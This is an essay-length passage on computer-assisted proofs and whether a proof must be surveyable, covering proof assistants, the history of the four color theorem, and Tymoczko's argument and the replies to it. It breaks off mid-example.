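# Computer-assisted proofs and chess endgame tablebases: knowledge that no human can survey

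## What it means to survey a proof, and the ways a proof can be too large to survey

In a computer-assisted proof, a computer carries out at least one necessary part that is too long to do by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced the first famous one in 1976, for the theorem that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. A chess endgame tablebase gives the value, under perfect play by both sides, of every position with a given small set of pieces. Mathematicians and chess players accept such results as certain, although no person has gone through everything that supports them, and usually no person could.

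A proof is surveyable if a competent person can go through all of it and see that each step follows. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four color theorem had no such proof. Philosophers have since disputed whether a proof must be surveyable, and new cases have continued to appear. The most recent is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released as computer code in November 2026.

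### Proofs in prose and formal proofs

A proof derives a statement from axioms, the starting assumptions of a theory, by steps that never lead from true statements to a false one. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. A reader who follows this doesn't have to trust anyone else that the result is true. Descartes demanded that mathematicians have "a clear vision of each step", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*.

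Published proofs rarely show every step. The argument about even numbers uses the distributive law without mentioning it, and a journal article leaves out far more because trained readers can fill in the routine steps. But the philosopher Don Fallis argued that accepted proofs can contain gaps that no mathematician has ever bridged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports his classification of gaps.

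A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. It is a proof in an exact symbolic language in which every step applies a stated rule, so that a program can check it. Hales, in *Formal Proof*, a survey from 2008, illustrates the level of detail with 1 + 1 = 2. Let S(n) stand for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

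The calculation unpacks the definition of 1, applies the rule for S(b), applies the rule for 0 and ends with the definition of 2.

Writing a proof out formally can make it much longer. In group theory, which studies operations such as addition in general terms, a neutral element leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. A group has only one neutral element: if e and f are both neutral, then e = e·f = f. That line is enough to convince a mathematician, but its formal counterpart takes about 30 lines, according to a count by Yehuda Rav given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*. Formal definitions can be far longer. Adrian Mathias calculated that the definition of the number 1 would take more than 4 trillion basic symbols to write out in the system of the French mathematicians who wrote together as Nicolas Bourbaki.

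Most mathematicians hold that a prose proof is rigorous if somebody could in principle turn it into a formal one. Bourbaki described this translation as a tedious exercise of patience and never meant anyone to carry it out. For a long time, hardly anyone tested whether it could be done.

### Proof assistants, kernels and the trusted base

Computers can do the tedious work of checking proofs. In 1968 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed the first program that could check general mathematical proofs. Its successors are proof assistants, software in which people write and check formal proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Isabelle are among the best known.

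The user of a proof assistant writes a script of fairly large commands, called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an expression or to settle a piece of arithmetic. The software expands the script into a much longer sequence of elementary inferences. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, calls the script the proof document and the expanded sequence the proof object. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, makes the final check of every step. In Lean, for example, each tactic has to produce something that the kernel then checks, so a complicated and badly programmed tactic may waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel.

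The kernel can be very small. HOL Light's has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms, and Hales put its length at under 500 lines of code. One rule derives a = c from a = b and b = c. The programming language lets users create theorems only through the kernel, however much code they add.

A small kernel can still contain bugs. Hales estimated that ordinary commercial software is released with about one bug per hundred lines, and at that rate 500 lines would contain five. But a competent person can survey 500 lines, even when the proofs the kernel checks are too large to survey, and logicians have read these. Hales reported that users had found about three to five bugs in each of the leading proof assistants over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof that had to be retracted because of such a bug, and it came from a system outside that leading group.

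A second safeguard is to check the same proof with another program. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant must let a skeptic verify its proofs with an independent checker, which can be small even if the proof is huge. If each of n checkers accepts a given bad proof with probability p, and their failures are independent, then all of them accept it with probability pⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance that three checkers all accept it is one in a billion. But the failures are probably not fully independent, since programmers who work from the same description of a logic can make the same mistake.

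The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted result to be true. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Andrew Appel, Neophytos Michael and colleagues tried to make it as small as possible for proofs about the safety of computer programs, and reduced it to the logic, the statement being proved and the checker. A fault in the compiler, the operating system or the processor could also make the checker give a wrong verdict. Hales concluded that engineers can keep lowering the chance of a false acceptance, but that confidence in any physical device still rests on scientific knowledge of how nature and technology behave.

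The statement is the part of the trusted base that no additional checker can protect. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but the file mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd". Every kernel would correctly accept the easy proof, because infinitely many pairs of odd numbers do differ by two. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. A person has to settle the second question by reading the statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually manageable, since a statement can be short even when its proof is enormous.

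### Knowing, checking and understanding

Around 1960, the future number theorist Carl Pomerance had five minutes in a school mathematics contest to factor 8051 without a calculator. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls that he knew a sure method, which was to try the possible divisors up to the square root of 8051, just under 90. If 8051 is a product of two smaller numbers, one of them can be no larger than that. Trying only primes, he would have ruled out 22 of them before reaching 83, which divides 8051. He spent his first minutes looking for a shortcut, began dividing too late and did not solve the problem in time.

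Anyone told that 8051 is 83 × 97 can confirm it in under a minute. 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3 = 249 leaves 8051. The check is the same whether the factors came from long division, a lucky guess or a program that nobody understands. The pair of factors is a certificate, data that lets a simple program confirm a result without repeating the search that found it.

Certificates are not always so short. The most direct certificate that 8053 is prime is a record of 24 failed divisions, one for each prime up to 89. Mathematicians have found cleverer certificates for primes, but the example shows a common difficulty. Producing something is enough to show that it exists, but showing that nothing of the kind exists may mean accounting for every place where it could be. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false constraints can all be met at once, faces this difficulty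 whenever the answer is no. Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematical Understanding* that the resulting proofs can run to terabytes.

A pupil may know that 8051 is not prime because a teacher said so, yet have no way to check it. Another pupil who has the factors can check it, but neither knows why those numbers are the factors. With the contest's shortcut, a pupil can see why. 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of squares always factors, here into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A pupil who sees this can also factor 8091, which is 90² − 3², without further help.

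Professional mathematicians are often in the first pupil's position. Frederick Almgren's proof of a basic theorem about soap films and their higher-dimensional counterparts fills 1,728 pages in preprint, and Hales wrote that he would consider himself very fortunate to work through it in a year. Most people who use such a theorem rely on those who have studied the proof.

Checking and understanding come apart even in a proof of three lines. Avigad gives two proofs of a fact that goes back to Diophantus: if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². The first proof is the identity

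(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity, since the terms −2abcd and +2abcd on the right cancel. A reader can check every symbol and still not know how anyone came up with the right-hand side.

The other proof uses complex numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The norm of such a number is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, which proves the theorem. This proof also shows where the identity in the first proof comes from. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and its two parts are the numbers that the first proof introduced without explanation. Both proofs establish the theorem equally well, but Avigad cites Henri Poincaré's remark that most people want to know why the steps of a demonstration come in one order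 rather than another, and do not think they have understood it until they do.

Understanding also helps people judge whether a proof is correct. A single bad step invalidates a long formal derivation, and people are poor at checking thousands of steps without a lapse. Avigad suggests that mathematicians become confident in a prose proof by understanding it, which would explain how they can be so reliable without writing the formal version. If that is right, a proof that nobody understands lacks one of the usual protections against error and has to be checked in some other way.

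### How support outgrows a reader

A proof can be too long to survey in several ways. Sometimes a human argument reduces a problem to a list of cases too long to go through by hand. The proof of the four color theorem, for example, left nearly two thousand map configurations to check. Sometimes the proof records a search too large to repeat by hand. The proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about coloring whole numbers in two colors, takes up 200 terabytes. Other proofs proceed from lemma to lemma in the usual way but are too long to read. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct a proof of the hypothesis with 17 million lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take sixteen years. A chess tablebase contains no argument to read. Each entry records a result, such as a win for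 White or a draw, without giving a reason.

These difficulties can occur together. The original proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, combined about 300 pages of text with 40,000 lines of computer code. Its referees gave up before they could certify it.

A proof written without a computer can also be too long for one person to survey. Baker (2025), in *Notes to Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, gives the example of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Many mathematicians worked on it over several decades, without essential help from computers, and the proof runs to thousands of pages across different journals. No individual can survey it, but people wrote every page and a community can divide up the reading, which would not help with a proof of 200 terabytes.

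Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, observes that people can survey tiny but arbitrary parts of the Pythagorean triples proof, which may build confidence in it. Such sampling is good for detecting errors that a program made throughout a proof, but very weak for finding an isolated one. If one step in a ten-million-step proof is wrong, a reader who checks a thousand steps at random has one chance in ten thousand of finding it. Ruling out a single bad step requires checking every step, which only a machine can do for a proof this large.

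### A priori knowledge

Using a machine to check a proof raised a philosophical problem, because philosophers had long treated mathematics as the standard example of a priori knowledge, which is knowledge whose justification does not rest on observation or experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* contrasts the proposition that all bachelors are unmarried, which anyone who understands the words can know to be true, with the proposition that it is raining outside, which people can know only from experience.

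The definition of a priori justification allows for the experience a person needs to grasp the concepts, such as learning what a bachelor is. It also allows the justification to be fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives the example of someone who works carefully through a mathematical proof and then receives evidence that it is probably mistaken. That evidence can undercut a justification that was a priori to begin with.

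A computer-assisted proof seemed to threaten this status because nobody could follow all of the reasoning, so belief in the theorem depended on the machine having worked properly. People learn whether a machine works properly by observation, as they do with a thermometer, so the theorem appeared to rest on experience too.

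## The four color theorem: a proof that needed a computer to check its cases

This problem arose with the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map of connected countries so that no two countries with a common stretch of border have the same color. Countries that meet only at a point may share one. Some maps need all four colors. Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany, for example, all border one another. Francis Guthrie asked whether four colors always suffice in 1852, while coloring a map of the counties of England. Mathematicians took 124 years to answer him (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

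The proofs work by contradiction. If some maps needed a fifth color, there would be one with the fewest countries, and four colors would suffice for every smaller map. The proofs rule out this smallest counterexample using a list of configurations, which are small groups of neighboring countries. The list is unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one configuration from the list. Each configuration is also reducible, meaning that any four-coloring of the rest of the map can be turned into a four-coloring of the whole map. The smallest counterexample would contain one of these configurations. The rest of that map would be smaller and so would have a four-coloring, which could be turned into a four-coloring of the whole map. This contradicts the assumption that the map needs a fifth color, so no counterexample exists.

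### Counting with Euler's formula

The problem is easier to work with as a graph. Each country's capital is a vertex, and an edge joins the capitals of every two neighboring countries. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. The task is now to color the vertices so that the two ends of every edge have different colors. If a region of the drawing has more than three sides, we can add another edge across it. Any coloring that works with the extra edges also works without them, so it is enough to color triangulations, in which every region, including the outer one, is a triangle.

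Euler's formula relates the numbers of vertices, edges and regions of such a drawing:

V − E + F = 2.

Each triangle has three sides and each edge is a side of two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Replacing F by 2E/3 gives E = 3V − 6. Adding up the degrees of all the vertices counts every edge twice, so the degrees sum to 2E = 6V − 12. The sum of (6 − degree) over all the vertices is therefore 6V − (6V − 12) = 12, however large the triangulation is.

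Since 12 is positive, at least one vertex must have degree 5 or less. The unavoidable list can therefore be very short, containing only single vertices of degree 5 or less. If all of these were reducible, the theorem would follow. In 1879, Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics, published a proof that they were.

### Kempe's proof and its mistake

If a vertex has degree 3 or less, we can remove it, color the rest of the graph with four colors, and put it back. Its neighbors use at most three colors, so at least one is free for it.

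A vertex v of degree 4 is harder to color if its neighbors have four different colors, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around v. The red neighbor and every vertex that can be reached from it through red and green vertices alone form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid coloring, because every colored vertex that borders the chain is blue or yellow.

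If the chain does not contain the green neighbor, the exchange turns the red neighbor green, and v can be red. If it does, a path of red and green vertices joins the red and green neighbors. This path and v form a loop that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one, and no path of blue and yellow vertices can cross it. Exchanging blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbor therefore turns that neighbor yellow without affecting the yellow one, and v can be blue. This argument is correct, and *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) still uses it.

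For degree 5, Kempe tried to use the same kind of exchange twice. Suppose the neighbors, in order, are v₁ red, v₂ blue, v₃ red, v₄ green and v₅ yellow. If the blue-green chain from v₂ does not contain v₄, or the blue-yellow chain from v₂ does not contain v₅, a single exchange makes blue available for v. Otherwise a blue-green path joins v₂ to v₄ and a blue-yellow path joins v₂ to v₅. The blue-green path separates v₃ from v₅, so exchanging red and yellow in the chain from v₃ turns v₃ yellow without changing v₅. The blue-yellow path separates v₁ from v₄, so exchanging red and green in the chain from v₁ turns v₁ green without changing v₄. Kempe concluded that after both exchanges no neighbor is red, so v can be red.

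Either exchange is valid by itself, but the first can spoil the second. The blue-green and blue-yellow paths can cross at a blue vertex, so part of the blue-yellow path may lie in the area that the blue-green path closes off around v₃. The first exchange may then turn a yellow vertex on that part red, which lets the red-green chain from v₁ pass through the blue-yellow path and reach v₄. The second exchange then turns v₄ red, leaving no free color for v.

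Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890, 11 years after Kempe's paper appeared, and salvaged enough of the argument to prove that five colors are always enough. Peter Guthrie Tait had given a second, independent proof in 1880, and mathematicians had accepted that one too, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. It was also wrong, and Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* credits Julius Petersen with finding the gap in 1891.

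Kempe's argument is short and has only a handful of cases, so any mathematician of the time could have gone through all of it. Those who did presumably believed they had seen each step follow. We can't infer an error rate from one episode, and perhaps few people read the paper closely once the problem seemed settled. But a reader can feel sure of having surveyed a proof and be mistaken, without noticing anything wrong while reading it.

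### Discharging and larger configurations

Since nobody could show that a single vertex of degree 5 was reducible, the list needed larger configurations in its place. In 1904 Paul Wernicke, a doctoral student in Göttingen, proved that if every vertex has degree 5 or more, then some vertex of degree 5 has a neighbor of degree 5 or 6. Wilson proves this by discharging, a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch published in 1969.

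Each vertex has a charge of 6 minus its degree, so a vertex of degree 5 has a charge of 1, a vertex of degree 6 has 0, a vertex of degree 7 has −1, and so on. The charges add up to 12. If Wernicke's claim is false, all the neighbors of every degree-5 vertex have degree 7 or more. Each degree-5 vertex then sends a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbors, which leaves it with a charge of 0. The degree-6 vertices still have a charge of 0.

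The neighbors of a vertex of degree k, where k is at least 7, form a ring around it. Two degree-5 vertices cannot be next to each other in the ring, so at most half of the k neighbors have degree 5. The vertex therefore receives at most k/10 and ends with at most 6 − k + k/10, which is −0.3 when k is 7 and lower for larger k. No vertex now has a positive charge, but the charges must still add up to 12 because they only moved between vertices. This contradiction proves the claim.

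Nobody could prove that Wernicke's two configurations, a degree-5 vertex next to another of degree 5 and a degree-5 vertex next to one of degree 6, were reducible, because they were too small. The later proofs use more complicated rules for moving charge. Under these rules, some vertices end with a positive charge, and the proof has to show that each of them lies in or near a reducible configuration. This task is finite because a vertex's final charge depends only on nearby vertices. In the proof Thomas co-wrote, it depends on vertices at most two steps away, and vertices of degree 12 or more can be treated alike. Thomas and his colleagues found most of their rules by trial and error, with no geometric intuition behind them.

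George Birkhoff showed in 1913 how to prove larger configurations reducible. His "diamond" consists of four vertices of degree 5 that form two triangles with a common side, surrounded by a ring of six vertices. The ring has 31 colorings, counting those that differ only by a renaming of the colors as the same. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe's exchanges convert each of the other 15 into one that does. The exchanges are valid here because they are made one at a time and the effect of each on the ring is tracked.

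The number of colorings roughly triples with each vertex added to the ring, from 2,461 for a ring of 10 to 199,291 for a ring of 14. Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher, programmed the test for reducibility. In the 1960s he and Heesch expected to need roughly ten thousand configurations, and they estimated that testing them could take 50,000 hours of computer time.

Heesch could often tell by looking whether a configuration was reducible, and he was right at least 80 percent of the time. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found a single configuration that would prove the whole theorem if it passed Birkhoff's kind of test for reducibility. Heesch recognized it from his list of configurations that had passed. News of a proof had already begun to spread when a recheck, after 26 hours of computing, showed that the configuration failed the test.

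### What Appel and Haken did, by hand and by machine

Wolfgang Haken was a student in Kiel when he heard Heesch lecture in 1948. At the University of Illinois he began working with Appel, an experienced programmer. Others had been collecting reducible configurations, hoping to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken and Appel first built an unavoidable set from configurations that looked likely to be reducible, then tested whether they were.

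Appel and Haken began with a program for the discharging as well. Late in 1975 they found that it needed major changes, and they chose to carry out the final version by hand instead of rewriting the program. That version had 487 discharging rules, and they investigated about 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged vertices. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped them read through the results.

Testing some 2,000 configurations for reducibility took about 1,200 hours of computer time. If a configuration took more than 90 minutes on one machine, or 30 minutes on a faster one, Appel and Haken dropped it and looked for a replacement. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take about five years of 40-hour weeks. The list had 1,936 configurations when they announced the proof in July 1976 and 1,482 when they published it in 1977, because they had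 found that many were repeats or contained others.

Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel went through the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typographical, and she corrected all but 50 herself. Repairing the rest took five days. Haken was impressed by how little damage the mistakes did. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could easily find others to replace it. Richard Lipton, a computer scientist who spoke with Haken around that time, compares this to the safety margin engineers build into a bridge (*The Four Color Theorem*, 2009).

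That is a good reason to think that the theorem is true and that a correct proof was close to the published one. It is a weaker reason to think that the published list was right, since a bad configuration can't be replaced until somebody notices it. The journal's referees were well qualified. Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, refereed the reducibility part, and Jean Mayer went through the discharging with Appel step by step. Yet in 1986 Appel and Haken wrote that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail.

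The fullest outside check that Thomas knew of was a master's thesis by Ulrich Schmidt, who got through about 40 percent of the discharging part in the year he had. Schmidt found an error that took Haken two weeks to correct. Rumors of a fatal flaw spread in the early 1980s, probably because of this error. Wilson reports no significant error in the proof apart from the one Schmidt found, a drawing error in one configuration, and some misprints. Appel and Haken published a corrected version as a book in 1989.

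### Polite applause

Haken presented the proof to a full lecture hall in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, had expected a great ovation but heard only polite applause. Many of the mathematicians there were uneasy about the use of a computer and suggested that the printouts might contain an error. Albers suspected that some of them hoped so. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist who had doubted that the method could work, wrote a verse comparing the result to the slaying of a sea monster. The head of one university's mathematics department would not let Appel and Haken meet the graduate students, arguing that a proof by such unsuitable means would discourage first-rate mathematicians from looking for a decent one.

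These reactions mixed two complaints. One was that the proof might be wrong. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) quotes Paul Halmos, who trusted a computer proof about as much as a reputable fortune teller, and Pierre Deligne, who said that computers make mistakes too and that their mistakes are harder to find. Tymoczko's argument that the theorem had no surveyable proof belongs with this complaint.

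The other complaint, which would stand even if every calculation were right, was that the proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Halmos also said that nobody learned anything from the proof. Ian Stewart wrote that "the answer appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof exhibits an unavoidable set of reducible configurations without giving a reason why one should exist. Appel did not dispute that the proof was inelegant and agreed that a cleaner one would be nicer.

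### Why Robertson and colleagues began again

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof. They gave up after a week and decided to find their own proof. According to Wilson, they were less worried about the computer than about the discharging, which Appel and Haken had done by hand and nobody had independently checked in full.

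Their proof, published in 1997, follows the same plan with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for the unavoidability part as well, because they considered machines more reliable than people for long case checks. The computer's record of this part has about 13,000 lines. A person can check any line, and in principle all of them, but each takes some thought, and Thomas admitted that he and his colleagues lacked the persistence. Nobody can do the same for reducibility, because the argument for the larger rings is too long to write out.

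They published their programs, which run in only a few hours on an ordinary computer. Two of Thomas's students rechecked the work, one by rewriting the unavoidability program in a different language. A student of Bojan Mohar then wrote his own programs and confirmed both parts. Agreement between separately written programs is better evidence than repeated runs of the same program, which would repeat any mistake in the code. Thomas conceded that nobody had proved the compiler or the hardware correct, but he thought a person checking so many cases was far more likely to make a mistake than different machines were to all make the same one.

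### Gonthier's formal proof

The programs remained a weak point. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, argues in *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008) that the most common "computer" error is really a programmer's error. In 2000 he formally proved that part of the 1997 code was correct. That left open whether he had correctly described what the code was supposed to do. Settling that required formalizing the entire proof, including the parts in prose, which he finished in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq.

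Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved once that its positive answers are always correct. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations, so the proof did not have to write out every case as a chain of inferences. For each of the 137 configurations with a ring of 14, the check involves about 20 million cases, but the formal proof takes only a few lines. The proof object does not record the individual steps of the computation, so an independent checker would have to repeat it.

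The proof has about 60,000 lines. Gonthier explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that a person needs to read only about 200 of them to know what it proves. Those lines define the real numbers, maps and adjacent regions. The definition of adjacency excludes points that belong to the borders of three or more regions. Otherwise, four square countries meeting at a point would all be neighbors of one another, and the area around them would need a fifth color. Each country must also be in one piece, because the theorem fails for countries with separate parts.

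People still had to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that had translated Coq into machine code. None of these is specific to the four color theorem, and people test them constantly on other work. Gonthier's proof removed the need to trust the hand-checked arguments and the special-purpose programs, so it addresses the complaint about reliability well. It also produced new mathematics, including a definition of planar maps that doesn't refer to drawings. But it still goes through the 633 configurations one by one, and it doesn't change the answer to Stewart's question about why such a list exists.

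### The proof of 2026

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof with more than 8,200 configurations, by six mathematicians and computer scientists including Mohar, Carsten Thomassen and Mikkel Thorup. Earlier proofs look for a reducible configuration where there is positive charge. The total charge is 12 whatever the size of the graph, and those proofs guarantee only one place where a reduction is possible. The new proof also finds configurations in flat areas, where the charge is zero after discharging. It also shows that the number of separate places where a reduction is possible grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Nield (2026), in *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution*, quotes Thomassen, who calls these places "handles" and said that nobody had known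 there were so many.

This makes coloring much faster, because a program can remove and restore many configurations at once. With the 1997 method, a map with ten times as many regions took about 100 times as long to color. A second paper by the same team, from October 2026, reduces this to about ten times as long, which is the best possible rate. Anyone can check a coloring by looking at every border once, without relying on the proof behind the program.

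The full theorem has no such shortcut, and the new proof of it depends on computers even more than the old ones did. Its programs have to cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighborhoods, which they sort into groups so that a machine with 256 processor cores can finish in a couple of hours. Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and verify the text and the code, but say that no human needs to look at the configurations. They did not produce a formal proof, partly because the proof assistant would need an accepted formal account of C++, the language of their programs, and the calculation is much larger than Gonthier's. They had Google's Gemini check the work, but note that this does not guarantee it is correct. Gonthier's proof therefore remains the better reason to be certain of the theorem, though the new one explains more about the graphs.

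People are still looking for a proof that needs no computer. In February 2026, *A Constructive Proof of the Four Color Theorem* (Ding) offered one that builds up a coloring region by region. But in October, Inoue and colleagues still wrote that all correct proofs use computers, and that incorrect ones have appeared regularly for more than a century. Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026).

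A proof that people could check by hand would probably need a new idea. In the 1960s Edward Moore constructed a map that contains no known reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or fewer. A list like Appel and Haken's must therefore include at least one configuration with a ring of 12 or more, and a ring of 12 has 22,144 colorings to check.

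## The dispute over whether a proof must be surveyable

Tymoczko accepted the four color theorem and agreed that Appel and Haken had given mathematicians good reason to believe it, but he denied that this was the kind of reason a proof normally gives. His 1979 paper drew replies from philosophers who thought his argument was mistaken but disagreed about where the mistake was.

### Tymoczko's argument

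Tymoczko began with three features of proofs, which Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, sets out in detail. Proofs are convincing, which is a fact about how mathematicians respond to them. They are surveyable, though checking the whole of one may take months. They are also formalizable, so somebody could write them out as formal proofs. Tymoczko thought that surveyability and formalizability help to explain why proofs convince people. His argument then runs as follows:

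1. A proof in the traditional sense is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. The 1976 proof convinces mathematicians, and most of them believe that it has a formal version. But nobody can survey the part in which the computer tested configurations for reducibility.
3. Mathematicians accept the results of those tests because they trust the computer and its program.
4. Their trust comes from experience with machines and programs, not from a proof.
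5. Anyone who accepts the theorem therefore relies partly on an experiment. Either the theorem has no proof, or the concept of proof has changed to let experiments in.

Tymoczko concluded that the concept of proof had changed, and that the four color theorem was the first mathematical proposition people knew a posteriori, that is, from experience. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) state the premise this argument mainly depends on: "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." Nobody can establish this by reasoning alone, because it is a claim about equipment.

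Formal proof does not close the gap. Mathematicians rarely see a formal proof. They normally believe that a theorem has one because they have surveyed a proof in prose and know how such proofs translate. In 1979 they believed that the four color theorem had one because a computer run had finished successfully. Gonthier has since produced a formal proof of the theorem, but it also needs a computer to run through the cases. The obstacle to surveying these proofs is their size. Some formal proofs are surveyable, as Paulson points out, and the designers of Mizar and of Isar, the proof language of Isabelle, meant people to read the proofs written in them.

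Some mathematicians would deny that computer proofs are convincing. *Accepted proofs* (2023) quotes one leading researcher who does not believe in them and says, "I believe in a proof if I understand it." But this objection is about understanding, while Tymoczko's argument is about what justifies the people who do believe the theorem.

The word "surveyable" is also ambiguous. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, find that Tymoczko uses it in three senses: that a person can take in a proof at a glance, verify it step by step, or carry out its calculations by hand. The argument needs the second sense, since hardly any long proof can be taken in at a glance. The verification must also be possible in practice because, as Womack notes, a person with unlimited time could survey the 1976 proof too.

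Secco and Pereira list four common beliefs that Tymoczko thought mathematicians would have to give up or modify: that they know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. Giving up the first belief doesn't require giving up the last. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the four color theorem only a posteriori, but adds that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's, so knowledge that depends on a machine is not necessarily less certain.

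### "Simon says"

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians to show what it means to appeal to a computer. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems that others have proved and some that nobody else can. At certain steps he writes only that the proof is too long to give but that he has verified it. Other Martians sometimes reconstruct the missing steps and sometimes fail. Because Simon is so good, they accept his results anyway and use them in their own proofs, with "Simon says" as the justification.

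Few people would accept "Simon says," an appeal to the word of a fictional genius, as a step in a proof. "The computer says" has the same form, and Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the computer but not Simon must have better evidence that the computer is reliable. That evidence can't be a surveyable proof of the result, since nobody has one. According to the biographical archive Celebratio Mathematica, some early critics of Appel and Haken made a similar comparison with a real genius, asking how "the computer says" differed from "it is true because von Neumann says it is."

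Womack objects that people know how computers work but have no idea how Simon does. The difference is real, and Tymoczko conceded it. But much of what people know about computers comes from physics and engineering, so the objection does not by itself show that knowledge gained from a computer proof is a priori.

In another of Tymoczko's examples, a supercomputer reports that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent. The proof is too long and complex for anyone to follow beyond the most general terms. Most mathematicians would probably suspect a computer error rather than give up the axioms, but they are so sure arithmetic is consistent that they would also suspect an error if a human colleague announced the same result. They could check a two-page derivation of the contradiction themselves, whereas for the supercomputer's proof they could only look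 for more evidence about whether the machines were reliable.

### Teller: surveying is how people check a proof

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. People want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them, but whether a derivation is correct does not depend on anyone being able to read it. Someone who cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated proof does not conclude that it is a proof in a new sense of the word, and Teller saw no more reason to conclude this about a computer's proof that nobody can follow.

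Teller held that computers extended people's means of surveying, as pencil and paper, tables of logarithms, slide rules and calculators had done before. The mathematician Edward Swart similarly argued that a proof that goes through a list of cases has the same structure whether the list is short enough to test in one's head or so long that only a computer can finish it. Teller's position also avoids an odd consequence of Tymoczko's. If a proof must be short enough to read in a lifetime, then whether something is a proof depends on how long people live and how fast they read.

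Teller also denied that running the program was an experiment. An experiment establishes something about a particular time and place, such as what a meter showed one afternoon, and repeating it may give a different reading. But a fact about numbers has no time or place, and anyone who repeats its proof with a sound method and no mistakes must get the same result.

Teller's argument is a convincing answer to the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but it is less convincing against the claim that people know the theorem from experience. Tymoczko can grant that a correct proof exists that nobody can read, and then ask how anyone knows it exists. Teller has to answer that a computer checked it. But whether a certain computer in Illinois worked properly in 1976 is a fact about a particular time and place, and people know such facts from experience.

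The comparison with a pencil is also weaker than it looks, because a person who calculates on paper takes every step and uses the pencil to record it, while the computer took steps that no person took. Tables of logarithms are a closer comparison, since their users rely on calculations they have not done. Israel Krakowski went further than Teller and said that the computer itself had surveyed the whole proof. Tymoczko answered that admitting computers to the American Mathematical Society would not solve the problem, since computers are tools and people still need a reason to trust them.

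### Detlefsen and Luker: ordinary calculation rests on trust too

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the 1976 proof relies on experience, but denied that this was new. They took up Tymoczko's own example of a theorem people know a priori, that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050. The proof, which goes back to Gauss, writes the numbers in two rows:

1, 2, 3, …, 49, 50

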